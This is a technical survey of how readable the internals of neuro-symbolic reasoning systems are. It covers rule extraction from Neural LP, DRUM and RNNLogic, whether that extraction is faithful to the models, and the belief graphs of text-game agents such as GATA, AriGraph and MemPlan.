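Neural LP (Neural Logic Programming) starts from facts alone, whereas a Logical Neural Network starts from rules that somebody has written. The facts stay in a knowledge graph outside the network, and a recurrent network learns which chains of facts predict missing facts. *Differentiable Learning of Logical Rules for Knowledge Base Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and Cohen, 2017) introduced the system and a procedure that writes out what it has learned as if-then rules. A person can read both the stored facts and the extracted rules. The stored facts are the ones the system uses, but work published five years later showed that the extracted rules account for only a small part of its predictions.

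### Rules as matrix products

A query consists of a relation and an entity, as in "what is in the kitchen?", and the answer is a ranked list of entities. Neural LP represents each relation R as a matrix M_R with one row and one column per entity. Entry (i, j) is 1 if R(i, j) is among the facts, and 0 otherwise. The query entity becomes a vector v with a 1 at that entity's position and 0 everywhere else.

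In the five-fact kitchen from the start of this report, multiplying M_in by the vector for "kitchen" gives 1s for the fridge and the drawer, which are directly in the kitchen. Multiplying the result by M_in again gives 1s for the carrot and the knife. So the product M_in M_in v does the work of this rule, with the kitchen as Z:

```
in(X, Z) ← in(X, Y), in(Y, Z)
```

Any rule whose conditions form a path from X to Z, called a chain rule, becomes a product in the same way. Neural LP learns only chain rules. The product also gives the number of paths, so an entity with two paths to the kitchen would get a 2.

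In principle, the system could give each possible rule its own confidence and add up all the products weighted by those confidences, but there are far too many rules. FB15K-237, a standard benchmark of general facts from the Freebase database, has 237 relations, which allow about 13 million chain rules with three conditions for any one conclusion. Yang and colleagues instead mix the relations before multiplying. At step t, relation k has a weight a_t^k, and the system multiplies by the weighted sum of all the relations' matrices. Three steps need only 711 weights. Multiplying out the three sums would give all 13 million products, each with a confidence equal to the product of its three weights.

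This alone would make every rule the same length. Neural LP therefore stores the result of each step and uses further weights, b, to choose among the earlier results:

u_0 = v

u_t = Σ_k a_t^k M_k (Σ_{τ<t} b_t^τ u_τ), for t = 1, …, T

u_{T+1} = Σ_{τ≤T} b_{T+1}^τ u_τ

T is the largest number of conditions a rule can have. A step that uses u_0 instead of the latest result starts a new, shorter chain. The final vector holds a score for every entity, and the scores determine the ranking.

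### What the controller's state depends on

A recurrent network, the controller, sets all of these weights:

h_t = update(h_{t-1}, input)

a_t = softmax(W h_t + c)

b_t = softmax([h_0, …, h_{t-1}]ᵀ h_t)

Softmax turns any list of numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1. A long short-term memory network, a common recurrent design, updates the controller's state of 128 numbers. The network receives the same vector, which represents the query relation, at every step except the last, when it receives an end marker.

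The controller computes h from the query relation alone, without the query entity, the facts or the intermediate results u. For the relation "in", it produces the same weights whether the question is about the kitchen, the house or a newly added shed. One could therefore run the controller once for each relation, store the weights and discard the controller without changing any answer.

The state h and the vectors u both change from step to step, but the vectors are much easier to inspect. They have one labelled coordinate per entity and contain everything the system has computed about the entity in question. The state h is as hard to read as any recurrent state, but it carries no information about where the carrot is, whereas a household robot's recurrent state could encode a belief about the carrot that its knowledge base lacks. Anything Neural LP has learned beyond its stored facts is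 in the attention weights, as general tendencies about which relations combine to predict which others. The question of completeness is therefore mainly whether the extracted rules capture what those weights do.

This holds even when the queries are in English. In a test on questions about films, Yang and colleagues kept only the words in each question that were among the 100 most frequent, and gave the controller the average of their vectors. They identified the film or person by matching words in the question to names in the knowledge base, and put that entity into u_0.

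Edits to the facts take effect at once because the matrices store the facts directly. If someone deletes the fact that the fridge is in the kitchen, one entry of M_in becomes 0 and the path from the carrot to the kitchen disappears. Yang and colleagues went further and removed from the training data every fact that shared an entity with the test questions. Neural LP still ranked the right answer in its top ten for 94% of questions on WN18, a benchmark drawn from the WordNet dictionary, and for 28% on a version of FB15K-237, down from 36% under ordinary training. TransE, which learns a separate vector for every entity, fell below 1% on both.

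Neural LP's results were strong for 2017. With ordinary training on WN18, it put the right answer in its top ten for 94.5% of questions, slightly below the best earlier method's 95.3%. On the film questions it reached 94.6% accuracy, against 93.9% for the best competitor. On two small datasets, about medical concepts and about kinship in an Australian community, it put the right answer in the top ten for at least 90% of questions, while an earlier rule learner reached 43% on the medical data and 59% on the kinship data. WN18 was an easy benchmark, though, because many of its relations also appear in reverse, so a rule with one condition is often enough. Later systems have outperformed Neural LP on the harder benchmarks.

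### Writing the rules out

The extraction procedure follows the same steps as the computation but tracks relations instead of entities. It starts with an empty rule body at confidence 1. At each step, it takes every partial body from the earlier steps, multiplies its confidence by the matching b weight, and extends it with each relation in turn, multiplying by that relation's a weight. After the final step, it keeps the rules whose confidence is above a threshold γ.

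Suppose the query relation is "uncle", with two steps and all the b weights on the latest result. At the step nearest the niece or nephew, the controller gives "mother" a weight of 0.7 and "aunt" 0.3. At the next it gives "brother" 0.6 and "husband" 0.4. Four rule bodies come out:

| | … of the mother (0.7) | … of the aunt (0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| brother (0.6) … | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| husband (0.4) … | 0.28 | 0.12 |

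A mother's brother is an uncle, and so is an aunt's husband. But a mother's husband is usually the father, and an aunt's brother may be too. With γ at 0.2, extraction keeps the correct rule about the mother's brother but also the wrong rule about the mother's husband, and it drops the correct rule about the aunt's husband.

The confidences that Yang and colleagues report are also relative. They divide each one by the highest confidence among rules with the same conclusion, so the top rule always gets 1.00. One rule with a confidence of 1.00 predicts that people marry in any place within their country of nationality. The score means only that no other rule for marriage locations had a higher confidence.

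### Why wrong rules rank highly

The uncle example shows a general problem with Neural LP that Sadeghian, Armandpour and colleagues identified in *DRUM* (2019). They trained Neural LP on a dataset of family relationships and looked at the three top-ranked rules for several conclusions. For both "wife" and "son", two of the three rules were wrong. The top rule for "wife" required one person to be the husband of a second, who was the husband of a third. The second-ranked rule for "son" made every brother a son.

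They explain that Neural LP doesn't have a separate confidence for each rule. Each number in the table above is a row weight multiplied by a column weight, which makes it a rank-one table. The scores of the two mixed rules, 0.28 and 0.18, therefore have the same product as the scores of the two correct rules, 0.42 and 0.12, and this holds for any weights. So at least one mixed rule must score at least as high as the weaker correct rule. Sadeghian and colleagues prove the corresponding result for longer rules. If two correct rules have three conditions each and no conditions in common, training for both also produces at least two other rules that score no lower than the weaker of the pair.

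For Neural LP, the theorem covers only rules of the maximum length. The rule that a brother is a son has a single condition, so the theorem doesn't cover it, but a similar mechanism explains it. The top-ranked rule for "son" correctly stated that a son's brother is also a son, so "brother" had a high weight at the last step. When that step uses u_0, it applies the same weight to "brother" alone.

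Sadeghian and colleagues' system, DRUM, adds up several such tables, each with weights from its own recurrent network. One table can then hold the mother's brother and another the aunt's husband, leaving the mixed cells empty. Sadeghian and colleagues prove that with enough tables the sum can represent any set of rules with any confidences. Two annotators read down each system's list of rules until they met an error, without knowing which system had produced it. For "sister" they accepted three of Neural LP's rules before the first error and ten of DRUM's. For "father" they accepted two and five, and for "uncle" six each. DRUM also predicted slightly better than Neural LP at the same rule length, ranking the right answer in the top ten for 37.3% of questions on FB15K-237 compared with 36.2%. Allowing three conditions per rule raised DRUM's figure to 51.6%.

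All of this concerns whether the rules are true of families. A false rule can still describe the system accurately if the network predicts that brothers are sons. An annotator who reads only the rules can't check what the network predicts.

### When rules and predictions disagree

Tena Cucala, Cuenca Grau and Motik, in *Faithful Approaches to Rule Learning* (2022), compare the rules directly with the model's predictions. Neural LP produces scores, so they add a threshold β and count a fact as predicted when its score exceeds it. They treat the extracted rules as a program in Datalog, a language of definite clauses like those in the kitchen example. They call the program sound or complete only if the property holds for every possible set of facts when the rules are applied once.

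The score of a predicted fact is a sum. Every rule body contributes its confidence multiplied by the number of ways in which it matches the facts. Suppose a network that keeps track of a fridge has learned this rule with confidence 0.3, and β is 0.5:

```
smells_of(X, Z) ← touches(X, Y), smells_of(Y, Z)
```

| Facts about the fridge | Matches | Score for "the butter smells of onion" | Predicted? |
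|---|---|---|---|
| The butter touches a leek that smells of onion | 1 | 0.3 | no |
| The butter also touches a shallot that smells of onion | 2 | 0.6 | yes |

If γ is 0.5, the procedure extracts no rule and leaves the prediction in the second row unexplained, so its account of the model is incomplete. If γ is 0.2, it extracts the rule, but the account is unsound because the rule also derives that the butter smells of onion in the first row, where the model predicts nothing.

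Soundness is easy to restore by setting γ to at least β. Tena Cucala and colleagues prove that the rules are then always sound. No weight is negative, so other rules cannot lower a score, and a single match of a rule with confidence above β is enough to put the fact's score over the threshold.

A better extraction procedure would not achieve completeness, because no Datalog program agrees with the fridge network on every set of facts. A Datalog rule can test whether its conditions match, but not how many times they do. Suppose some program did agree with the network. A program is finite, so some names don't occur in it, and we can assume that "shallot" is one of them. If we replace "shallot" with "leek" throughout the facts from the second row, any facts that met a rule's conditions still meet them, so the program still derives that the butter smells of onion. But the renamed facts are exactly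 those of the first row, for which the network predicts nothing, which contradicts the assumption. Tena Cucala and colleagues give this argument with a confidence of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.75.

The rules can miss predictions for reasons other than counting. The same body can arise by several routes, for example when a single condition is added at step 1 or at step 2, and the procedure compares each route with the threshold γ separately. Two routes that contribute 0.3 each give a score of 0.6 from a single match, but neither passes if γ is 0.5. Two different bodies that contribute 0.3 each can also combine to predict a fact that neither predicts alone. A better procedure could fix both problems, by adding up the routes and by writing a longer rule that contains both bodies, but Datalog cannot express the counting.

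The complete list of rules with their confidences, together with the instruction to add the confidences up over all matches, is a faithful account. But with 237 relations and three conditions, it would have some 13 million entries for each conclusion. Lowering γ to 0 leads to the same list. The extracted rules would then be complete, because every prediction needs at least one match with a positive confidence. However, softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so they would include every possible chain rule, and as plain rules without confidences they would derive far too much.

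Tena Cucala and colleagues trained Neural LP, with rules of up to three conditions, on twelve benchmarks, four from each of three knowledge graphs. They set γ equal to β, which gives the largest list of rules guaranteed to be sound, and measured how many of the model's predictions those rules derived.

| Benchmarks | Share of predictions that the extracted rules derive |
|---|---|
| Four from FB15K-237 | 1.0% to 4.2% at β = 0.001; 0.09% to 0.21% at β = 0.01; none at β = 0.5 |
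| Four from NELL-995 | often under 3% |
| Four from WN18RR, a harder version of WN18 | typically 5% to 30% |

On the FB15K-237 benchmarks with β at 0.01, the rules explain one or two predictions in a thousand. The shares fall so quickly because a rule's confidence is the product of seven weights, three for relations and four for memory. If each weight were 0.5, the product would be about 0.008, which is below the threshold of 0.01. The predictions above that threshold therefore come mostly from many weak contributions that add up, none of which appears in the list.

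The extracted rules would seem plausible to a reader, and the guarantee of soundness would hold, but the rules would still be a poor guide to the system's predictions.

### Replacing sums with maxima

Because the trouble comes from adding contributions, Tena Cucala and colleagues propose max-Neural-LP, which has the same weights and controller but takes the largest contribution wherever Neural LP adds them up. A fact's score is then the highest confidence among the rules that match. In the fridge example, two matches at 0.3 now give 0.3, and the model predicts nothing in either row. When γ equals β, Yang and colleagues' extraction procedure yields sound and complete rules for this model. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* had already described a system that takes the maximum over a rule's matches, though it still adds across rules.

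The program extracted from max-Neural-LP gives the same results as the network on every set of facts, so it can also replace the network. A reader could then work out in advance how editing a rule would change the system's behaviour. Editing the rules extracted from an ordinary Neural LP model does not change the model's behaviour, because the model does not use them.

The experiments on Logical Neural Networks did not show how much accuracy is lost by making a model readable. Here, max-Neural-LP, which has the restriction, can be compared directly with Neural LP, which does not, on the twelve benchmarks. Max-Neural-LP was more accurate on nine and less accurate on three. The two largest losses were on WN18RR benchmarks, where accuracy fell from 48.4% to 26.8% and from 46.0% to 17.0%. Neural LP had stayed near 50% there because half of the test facts were false and it predicted almost nothing.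 It found fewer than 1% of the true facts, while max-Neural-LP found 7.7% and 4.3% of them but also predicted many false ones. The area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance over many thresholds, was higher for max-Neural-LP on all eight benchmarks from the other two graphs and for Neural LP on all four from WN18RR, by at most 2.5 percentage points.

So faithfulness reduced performance only a little in this experiment, although neither model was very good. The faithful rules may still be hard to read, because the threshold that worked best for max-Neural-LP was typically around 0.00001, and a threshold that low can let in a great many rules.

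### Exact rules for DRUM

DRUM adds several tables, which deals with the mixed rules but not the counting. Wang, Tena Cucala and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful Rule Extraction for Differentiable Rule Learning Models*, prove that DRUM has the same limits as Neural LP. A high enough extraction threshold makes its rules sound, but some DRUM models have no faithful Datalog program. In their tests on the same twelve benchmarks, the extracted rules derived less than 7% of DRUM's predictions.

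They then extend the rule language so that it can count. The extension allows a rule to require that two variables stand for different entities, and this is enough to express the fridge example exactly:

```
smells_of(X, Z) ← touches(X, Y1), smells_of(Y1, Z),
                  touches(X, Y2), smells_of(Y2, Z), Y1 ≠ Y2
```

A rule never needs to count more than ⌊β/φ⌋ + 1 matches of a body with confidence φ, because that many are always enough to pass the threshold β. For a confidence of 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the limit is two. The number of relevant combinations is therefore finite, and Wang and colleagues give an algorithm that goes through all of them and produces a faithful program for any DRUM model.

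The algorithm is far too slow to use. The smallest WN18RR benchmark has nine relations, and each can also apply in reverse, which makes 18 possible conditions and 342 possible bodies of one or two conditions. Even if the count for each body never exceeded two, there would be about 10^160 combinations for each conclusion. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and offer two ways around it.

One approach is to explain DRUM's predictions on a single set of facts. For each fact that DRUM predicts, the algorithm collects the paths behind it and writes a rule that requires those paths, which gives a record of why the system made the prediction. The resulting rules are sound on any facts, and complete for the facts used to extract them. If new facts arrive, the rules may miss some predictions, and someone has to run the algorithm again. Extraction took a few seconds or less on most benchmarks. The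 slowest took nearly three minutes, because a few entities had so many connections that the algorithm had to follow as many as 1.5 million paths.

The other way is to restrict the model. One restricted version, SMDRUM, takes the best match within each of its tables and still adds across the tables. A faithful program for it exists in plain Datalog, but with three tables and three conditions per chain the extraction had not finished after three hours on the smallest FB15K-237 benchmark. MMDRUM takes the maximum everywhere, like max-Neural-LP, and extraction took ten seconds at most. Its cost shows in the F1 score, which combines the share of predictions that are true with the share of true facts that the model finds:

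| Benchmarks | DRUM | MMDRUM |
|---|---|---|
| FB15K-237, four versions | 45.9 to 58.7 | 46.0 to 57.1 |
| NELL-995, version 1 | 85.4 | 31.9 |
| NELL-995, versions 2 to 4 | 69.5 to 71.6 | 69.2 to 71.6 |
| WN18RR, four versions | 43.4 to 75.6 | 33.1 to 68.4 |
| Family relationships | 89.4 | 93.1 |

Dropping the sums made almost no difference on seven of these benchmarks, and MMDRUM did better on the family data. On each WN18RR benchmark, MMDRUM lost between 6 and 14 points. On the first NELL-995 version, all of its predictions were true, but it found only 19% of the missing facts, while DRUM found 76%. SMDRUM recovered most of that difference, with an F1 of 81.4, so the loss on that benchmark came mainly from no longer adding across tables. Combining weak evidence seems to help on some datasets and not on others, and I can't see a way to tell which from the number of relations or facts.

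Extracted rules can be faithful to the model and still be false. One of the top rules that Wang and colleagues extracted from MMDRUM on the family data is that the brother of someone's brother is also their brother. If Tom and Bill are brothers, this implies that Tom is his own brother. Because the rules are faithful, the model must make the same mistake. If the rule had been extracted from an ordinary Neural LP or DRUM model with a low threshold, the mistake might have been in the extraction alone.

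### RNNLogic

In Neural LP and DRUM, rules exist only as products of weights until someone extracts them. In RNNLogic (Qu et al., 2021), a recurrent network generates whole rules, and a separate predictor applies them to the knowledge graph. Each rule has its own weight, so a good rule about the mother's brother doesn't raise the confidence of a bad one about the mother's husband.

This also seems to help prediction. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* compares the systems by mean reciprocal rank, the average of 1 divided by the rank of the right answer. A version of RNNLogic that uses only rules reached 45.5% on WN18RR and 28.8% on FB15K-237. DRUM reached 34.8% and 17.5%, and Neural LP 33.7% and 17.4%. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the RNNLogic results come from the RNNLogic paper and the others from new runs.

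The advantage is that a reader can inspect the rules before the system makes any prediction. Whether the rules fully explain the predictions depends on the predictor. If it adds up weights over all the matches of a rule, its predictions will depend on counts, as Neural LP's do, and the rules without their weights will not determine them. RNNLogic also has a version that uses embeddings (learned vectors). The rules do not include what these vectors contribute to a score, so even a reader with every rule and weight could not work out all of that version's answers. Tena Cucala and colleagues plan to extend their analysis to other systems, including RNNLogic.

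## GATA: a game-playing agent whose belief graph comes from a recurrent state

GATA (the Graph Aided Transformer Agent) plays text-based games and keeps its memory of each game in a recurrent state. Unlike Neural LP, it has no separate store of facts. At every step it decodes the recurrent state into a belief graph, whose entities and relations are meant to represent what the agent currently takes to be true. *Learning Dynamic Belief Graphs to Generalize on Text-Based Games* (Adhikari, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) introduced GATA and found that the graph helps it play. That finding doesn't establish whether a person can read the agent's beliefs from the graph.

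### Cooking games and earlier graphs

GATA's games come from TextWorld, which *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (Osborne, Nõmm and Freitas, 2021) describes as a logic engine for creating game worlds. The player reads a description of the current room and answers with a short command, such as "open fridge". In the cooking games, a cookbook gives a recipe, and the player earns a point for each ingredient collected and each one processed correctly. Slicing a carrot that should be diced ends the game. The easiest games have one ingredient and one room, and harder ones have up to three ingredients and six rooms.

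The player sees only the current room, so an agent needs to remember the rest. TextWorld stores the game's state as a set of logical atoms. Researchers can therefore extract a true graph at any step, either of the whole game or of what the player has seen so far, and compare an agent's graph with it.

The first agents with knowledge graphs used rules to fill them. Ammanabrolu and Riedl's agent combined OpenIE, a general tool for extracting triples from sentences, with several rules written for the game. According to *TALES* (2025), a set of text-adventure benchmarks, it also used the graph to filter out commands irrelevant to the current state. A later agent by Ammanabrolu and Hausknecht filled the gaps in command templates, such as "take … from …", only with entities already in its graph. Deleting the lantern from that graph would rule out every templated command that mentions it, regardless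 of the neural network's output. The agent's designers built in this one effect of an edit, but the network still chose among the remaining commands.

Zelinka, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Building Dynamic Knowledge Graphs from Text-based Games*, replaced the rules with a trained network that writes update commands. If the player takes the carrot out of the fridge, for example, the network should write:

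```
add(carrot, player, in)
delete(carrot, fridge, in)
```

The result is an ordinary knowledge graph that anyone can read, but it may be inaccurate. Given the true graph from the previous step, the best model wrote update commands with an F1 score of 0.96. When it had to build on its own graph from the start of a game, the final graph's F1 was only 0.70. The first score measures commands and the second measures stored facts, but Zelinka and colleagues attribute the drop to errors that accumulate from step to step. They also found that the models did relatively badly when the player prepared a meal. The game then reports the meal without listing the ingredients it used up, so the network has to infer from its graph which ones to delete. A mistake could leave the carrot in the graph after the player has cooked it.

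### From text to graph

GATA replaces these written updates with three learned functions:

Δg_t = f_Δ(G_{t−1}, O_t, A_{t−1})

h_t = RNN(Δg_t, h_{t−1})

G_t = f_d(h_t)

Here O_t is the text the game returns at step t, A_{t−1} is the command that produced it, and G_{t−1} is the previous belief graph. The function f_Δ encodes all three and combines them into an update, Δg_t, a vector of 256 numbers. A recurrent network uses the update to revise the state h_t, which has 64 numbers. A two-layer decoder, f_d, then turns h_t into the new graph.

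The graph has one number, between −1 and 1, for every combination of a relation and two entities. With 10 relations and 99 entities, that is 10 × 99 × 99 = 98,010 numbers. The number at (in, carrot, fridge) is supposed to give the strength of the relation "in" from the carrot to the fridge. Adhikari and colleagues supply the names of the relations and entities, and training determines everything else.

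GATA decodes the whole graph afresh from h_t at each step, although the paper also writes the process as G_t = G_{t−1} ⊕ Δg_t, which suggests that GATA edits an existing graph. Unlike the atoms in the Apperception Engine, no entry persists on its own, so the carrot stays in the fridge from one graph to the next only if the network preserves that information.

Because 64 numbers determine all 98,010 entries, the entries can't vary independently. Each is a weighted sum of the same 64 intermediate values, plus a constant, squeezed into the range from −1 to 1. Moving the carrot changes two triples in Zelinka and colleagues' graph, whereas any change in GATA's state will usually shift many entries at once, including some unrelated to the carrot.

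The decoder can also leave out information in h_t. Its intermediate layer has 64 units that output zero whenever their input is negative. If any unit has a negative input, the graph depends on at most 63 weighted sums of the 64 numbers in h_t, so h_t can change slightly in some direction without changing the graph. That change may still affect later graphs, because h_t goes directly into the next update.

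A separate network, the action selector, chooses the commands. It receives the graph, the list of possible commands and, in some versions, the current text, but never h_t. This design means that GATA's memory can influence the current move only through the graph. The graph therefore contains all the memory used for that move, but not everything GATA retains for later moves.

Because of this design, an edit to the graph might not last. Suppose someone changes the entries so that the carrot is in the drawer instead of the fridge. The action selector would receive the edited graph for the current move. At the next step, the edit would affect the new state only through Δg, while h would still contain any earlier information about the fridge, so the new graph might put the carrot back there. A lasting edit would probably have to change h itself, which has no labels. Adhikari and colleagues report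 no experiment that edits the graph or the state during a game.

### Training without true graphs

Adhikari and colleagues first train the part that produces the graph, then freeze it and train the action selector on the points scored in games. The first stage uses walkthroughs of a separate set of cooking games, with random detours, and one of two training tasks that don't require true graphs.

In observation generation, another network has to reproduce the current text word by word from the graph and the last command. The loss is

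L = −Σ_i log p(O_t^i | O_t^1, …, O_t^{i−1}, G_t, A_{t−1})

where O_t^i is the i-th word. It is low when the network gives each correct word a high probability, so the graph has to contain whatever helps to predict the text.

In contrastive observation classification, a network receives the graph and a text, and predicts whether the text is the real one or one picked at random from elsewhere in the data. Training raises log D for real texts and log(1 − D) for the others, where D is the probability that the network assigns to "real". This task doesn't require the graph to help with grammar or word order. The trained classifier was 97% accurate on test data.

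One published example of the first task shows roughly what a graph can hold. The game's kitchen had a cookbook on the table, and a knife and a raw purple potato on the counter. The generated text swapped the positions of the cookbook and the knife, and left out the potato. The fridge contained a chicken wing, a chicken leg and some cheese, but the text mentioned only the leg. The mistakes may be in the graph or in the network that turned it into words, and the text alone isn't enough to tell which.

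Neither task compares an entry in the graph with a fact. GATA could give (in, carrot, fridge) a value of −0.8 whenever the carrot was in the fridge and 0.8 otherwise, and the networks that use the graph could do both tasks just as well if they learned the same convention. The names still have some influence, because the network that encodes the graph uses vectors for the words "carrot", "fridge" and "in" when it passes information between entities. Adhikari and colleagues call this a weak grounding.

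### The price of a readable graph

To measure how much the graph helps, Adhikari and colleagues compared GATA with an agent that receives only the current text. They also tested two variants with readable graphs. GATA-GTP builds a discrete graph with Zelinka and colleagues' method, using an updater trained on true graphs. GATA-GTF receives the true graph of the whole game at every step. The table shows the average improvement over the text-only agent across five difficulty levels, each with 20 and with 100 training games.

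| Agent | Graph | Graph only | Graph and text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GATA, trained by observation generation | learned, continuous | +8.0% | +20.4% |
| GATA, trained by contrastive classification | learned, continuous | +20.2% | +24.2% |
| GATA-GTP | discrete, updater trained on true graphs | −1.2% | +14.9% |
| GATA-GTF | true full graph | +81.6% | +54.6% |

A text-only agent with a recurrent memory but no graph improved by 3.9%. So the learned graph seems to help, while the discrete graph seems to help less when the agent also receives the text, and not at all when it doesn't. Making the graph readable may therefore reduce the improvement by about 9 percentage points with text and 21 without.

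The last row counts against that conclusion. The true graph is fully readable, and GATA-GTF, the agent that used it, did far better than any other. A discrete format therefore doesn't prevent good play when the contents are correct. But the true graph also includes rooms that the player has never entered, which no real memory could provide. Testing an agent that received the true graph of only what it had seen would separate the benefit of accurate memory from that of the extra information, but Adhikari and colleagues report no such agent.

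GATA and GATA-GTP differ in more than readability. GATA learns from text and revises a recurrent state, while GATA-GTP learns from true graphs and writes commands to update its graph. Adhikari and colleagues suspect that errors accumulate in the discrete version and that the continuous one recovers from them more easily. The drop in Zelinka and colleagues' scores makes this plausible, but the problem would lie in one way of updating a discrete graph, not in readable graphs in general.

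The percentages also vary with the starting weights and depend heavily on one setting. The 24.2% gain comes from a version in which part of the action selector started from random weights. When the same part started from pre-trained weights, the gain was 6.7%. For the discrete graph with text, four different starting points gave results from −5.2% to +14.9%. Much of the 24.2% average comes from the third difficulty level with 20 training games, where the score rose from 16.7 to 41.7. The average gain over the other nine settings is about 10%. GATA-GTP with text also scored 41.7 in that setting, and its average gain over the other nine is close to zero.

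GATA's code also had two errors in how it trained the action selector, which Tuli, Li and colleagues (2022) identified in *Learning to Follow Instructions in Text-Based Games*. It mistakenly added the next step's reward to the learning target, and it mishandled the ends of games. Correcting these errors improved GATA's performance considerably. Tuli and colleagues describe the discrete version as performing similarly to the best continuous one, so the errors may partly explain the original gap.

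### What the learned graph contains

Adhikari and colleagues do not expect the learned graph to be interpretable or sparse. They note that some of its features may reflect the grammar of the game's text, or anything else that helps with the training tasks, instead of relations between objects. In an appendix, they say the graphs are technically "recurrent hidden states that encode the game state". When they plotted the entries for the relation "is", they found it helpful to first subtract the average graph over all games and steps. Someone reading an entry would therefore need to know its usual value.

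Adhikari and colleagues used a probe to test whether the graph contains information about true relations. For each pair of entities, the probe receives the graph's ten numbers for that pair, along with a fixed vector for each entity, and predicts which of the ten relations hold between them. They made the probe linear because they assumed that useful information should be easy to extract. They trained it on walkthroughs of 100 games and tested it on another 20.

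Some pairs are easy to guess without the graph. The only relation that can hold between the player and the kitchen is "at", for example, so a probe could memorise it. The data therefore included plausible pairs with no current relation, such as the player and the kitchen while the player is in the bedroom. The scores are the shares of test pairs for which the probe got all ten relations right:

| Input to the probe | Related pairs | Unrelated pairs | Average |
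|---|---|---|---|
| Random numbers | 0% | 99% | 49% |
| State of a recurrent network without a graph | 61% | 83% | 72% |
| GATA's graph, contrastive classification | 65% | 84% | 75% |
| GATA's graph, observation generation | 70% | 86% | 78% |
| True graph of what the player has seen | 97% | 96% | 97% |

Comparison with random numbers clearly shows that the belief graphs contain information about relations. The second row matters more for readability. Adhikari and colleagues trained the network in that row on the observation generation task and gave the probe its recurrent state, with no graph. The probe scored only 6 points lower on this state than on the better of GATA's graphs. Arranging the memory as a labelled graph made true relations a little easier to extract, at least for a linear probe, but most of what the probe found was also available in an unlabelled vector.

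Even with the better graph, the probe missed or mislabelled 30% of the related pairs and found relations in 14% of the unrelated ones. These false relations would be a serious problem in a complete printout of the graph. In Zelinka and colleagues' data, which have the same number of entities, graphs average about 43 connections among 9,801 possible pairs. If the probe found relations in 14% of the unconnected pairs, the printout would contain nearly 1,400 false connections. The true number may well be lower, because the test used plausible pairs and most pairs are not plausible, but the real connections could still be hard to pick out.

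When the probe makes an error, GATA may have lost the information, or the graph may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't extract. Adhikari and colleagues mention both possibilities. A correct prediction doesn't show that the action selector uses the relation.

### A readable fact that the agent ignores

Tuli and colleagues came closer to testing whether the agent uses its belief graph. They worked with the discrete version of GATA, whose graph a person can read directly. After the player opens the cookbook, this graph can contain triples such as (apple, needs, cut), which state what the recipe requires. An agent that acted on this triple would cut the apple.

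The trained agents opened the cookbook in at most 3 of 20 test games at the two difficulty levels tested. Tuli and colleagues also trained agents on games without the instructions and the recipe, so that no "needs" relation could enter the graph, and the scores hardly changed. When they forced the agent to open the cookbook on its first move, which put the "needs" relations into the graph, its scores did not improve.

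Opening the cookbook earns no points, which may be why the agents didn't learn to do it. After the forced reading, the graph contained a triple correctly stating that the apple needed cutting, but the agent apparently made no use of it. If a belief is information that a system carries and acts on, the triple was not one of the agent's beliefs. The graph was therefore not a sound account of those beliefs, even though the triple's meaning was clear.

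Tuli and colleagues then gave the agent a second readable object, a formula in linear temporal logic, which can express requirements about the future. For a recipe with a carrot and an apple, part of the formula might be "eventually the player has the carrot, and eventually the player has the apple". The program uses the belief graph to update the formula. Once the graph shows that the player has the carrot, the program deletes the first half and passes the rest to the action selector. The agent also gets extra reward for completing an instruction.

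This version scored higher than GATA and finished many more of the games at the second difficulty level. When Tuli and colleagues stopped updating the formula, scores fell below those of the agents with no formula. The agent's choices evidently depended on the formula. They must also depend on the graph's entries about the carrot, because a false entry would delete a requirement that the player hadn't met. But none of these experiments edits an individual fact in a trained agent's graph, so they don't show how the agent would respond to such an edit.

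Some agents also use information from outside the belief graph. Murugesan, Atzeni and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Text-based Reinforcement Learning Agents with Commonsense Knowledge*, merged a belief graph with facts from ConceptNet, a public knowledge graph of common sense, for games in which the player tidies a kitchen. The merged graph can contain both a belief that the apple is on the table, which describes where it is now, and a ConceptNet fact that places apples in refrigerators, which in this game describes where it should go. The agent chooses its commands from both the graph and a recurrent state that summarises all the text so far, so its graph, unlike GATA's, doesn't contain all the memory behind the current move.

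### Graph memory in later agents

Later designers used large language models to extract facts. In *AriGraph* (2024), the agent turns each observation into triples and also stores the observation itself, linked to the triples that came from it. A reader can trace every fact back to the text behind it, which is impossible with GATA's 98,010 numbers. But a language model chooses the command using the retrieved memories as context, and the graph doesn't show how the model weighs them. *Memorilla* (2026) also plays TextWorld games, some with as many as 65 rooms, but it compresses records of past turns into vectors, so the model that chooses the command gets its memory in a form that nobody can read directly.

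*MemPlan* (Song and Hoehndorf, 2026) also takes the choice of moves away from the language model and gives it to a conventional planning program. A small language model translates each observation into triples and each planned action into a game command. The planner uses written rules about what each action requires and changes. Before every move, MemPlan gives it a new planning problem built from the current observation and the stored triples.

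The memory affects the plan in two ways. If the agent needs a carrot and hasn't found one, the planner considers places to look, and each check has a cost:

cost = 1 + 10 × max(0, 0.5 − relevance)

The relevance, between 0 and 1, comes from comparing the goal with what the memory contains about each place. Checking a fridge with a relevance of 0.6 has a cost of 1, and checking a bookshelf with a relevance of 0.2 has a cost of 4, so the planner tends to try the fridge first. If the carrot isn't there, MemPlan stores that fact as negative memory and excludes the fridge from later plans.

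Song and Hoehndorf removed these parts in turn on seven TextWorld tasks, with three runs of each:

| Version | Score | Steps | Repeated checks per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete MemPlan | 1.00 | 31 | 0 |
| Same cost for every place | 1.00 | 38 | 1 |
| No negative memory | 0.64 | 60 | 12 |

Without negative memory, the agent kept returning to places it had already searched, as expected given the facts it had lost. This is good evidence that the stored facts guide behaviour, although the test removed a whole category of facts rather than editing one. The effect of a single edit is also fairly easy to predict. If someone deletes the record that the carrot isn't in the fridge, the fridge becomes a possible location again.

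MemPlan has no recurrent state that carries hidden information between moves, so a reader can inspect everything it remembers. Learned components still affect the result, because a neural network computes the relevance scores and a language model writes the facts. Song and Hoehndorf acknowledge that if the language model misreads an observation, MemPlan may permanently rule out the right place. MemPlan also needs a complete set of rules for the game, and they tested it only in simulated text environments. It did not sacrifice performance for readability in their comparison on the same seven tasks, where it scored highest, ahead of AriGraph and several other agents whose language models chose the moves.

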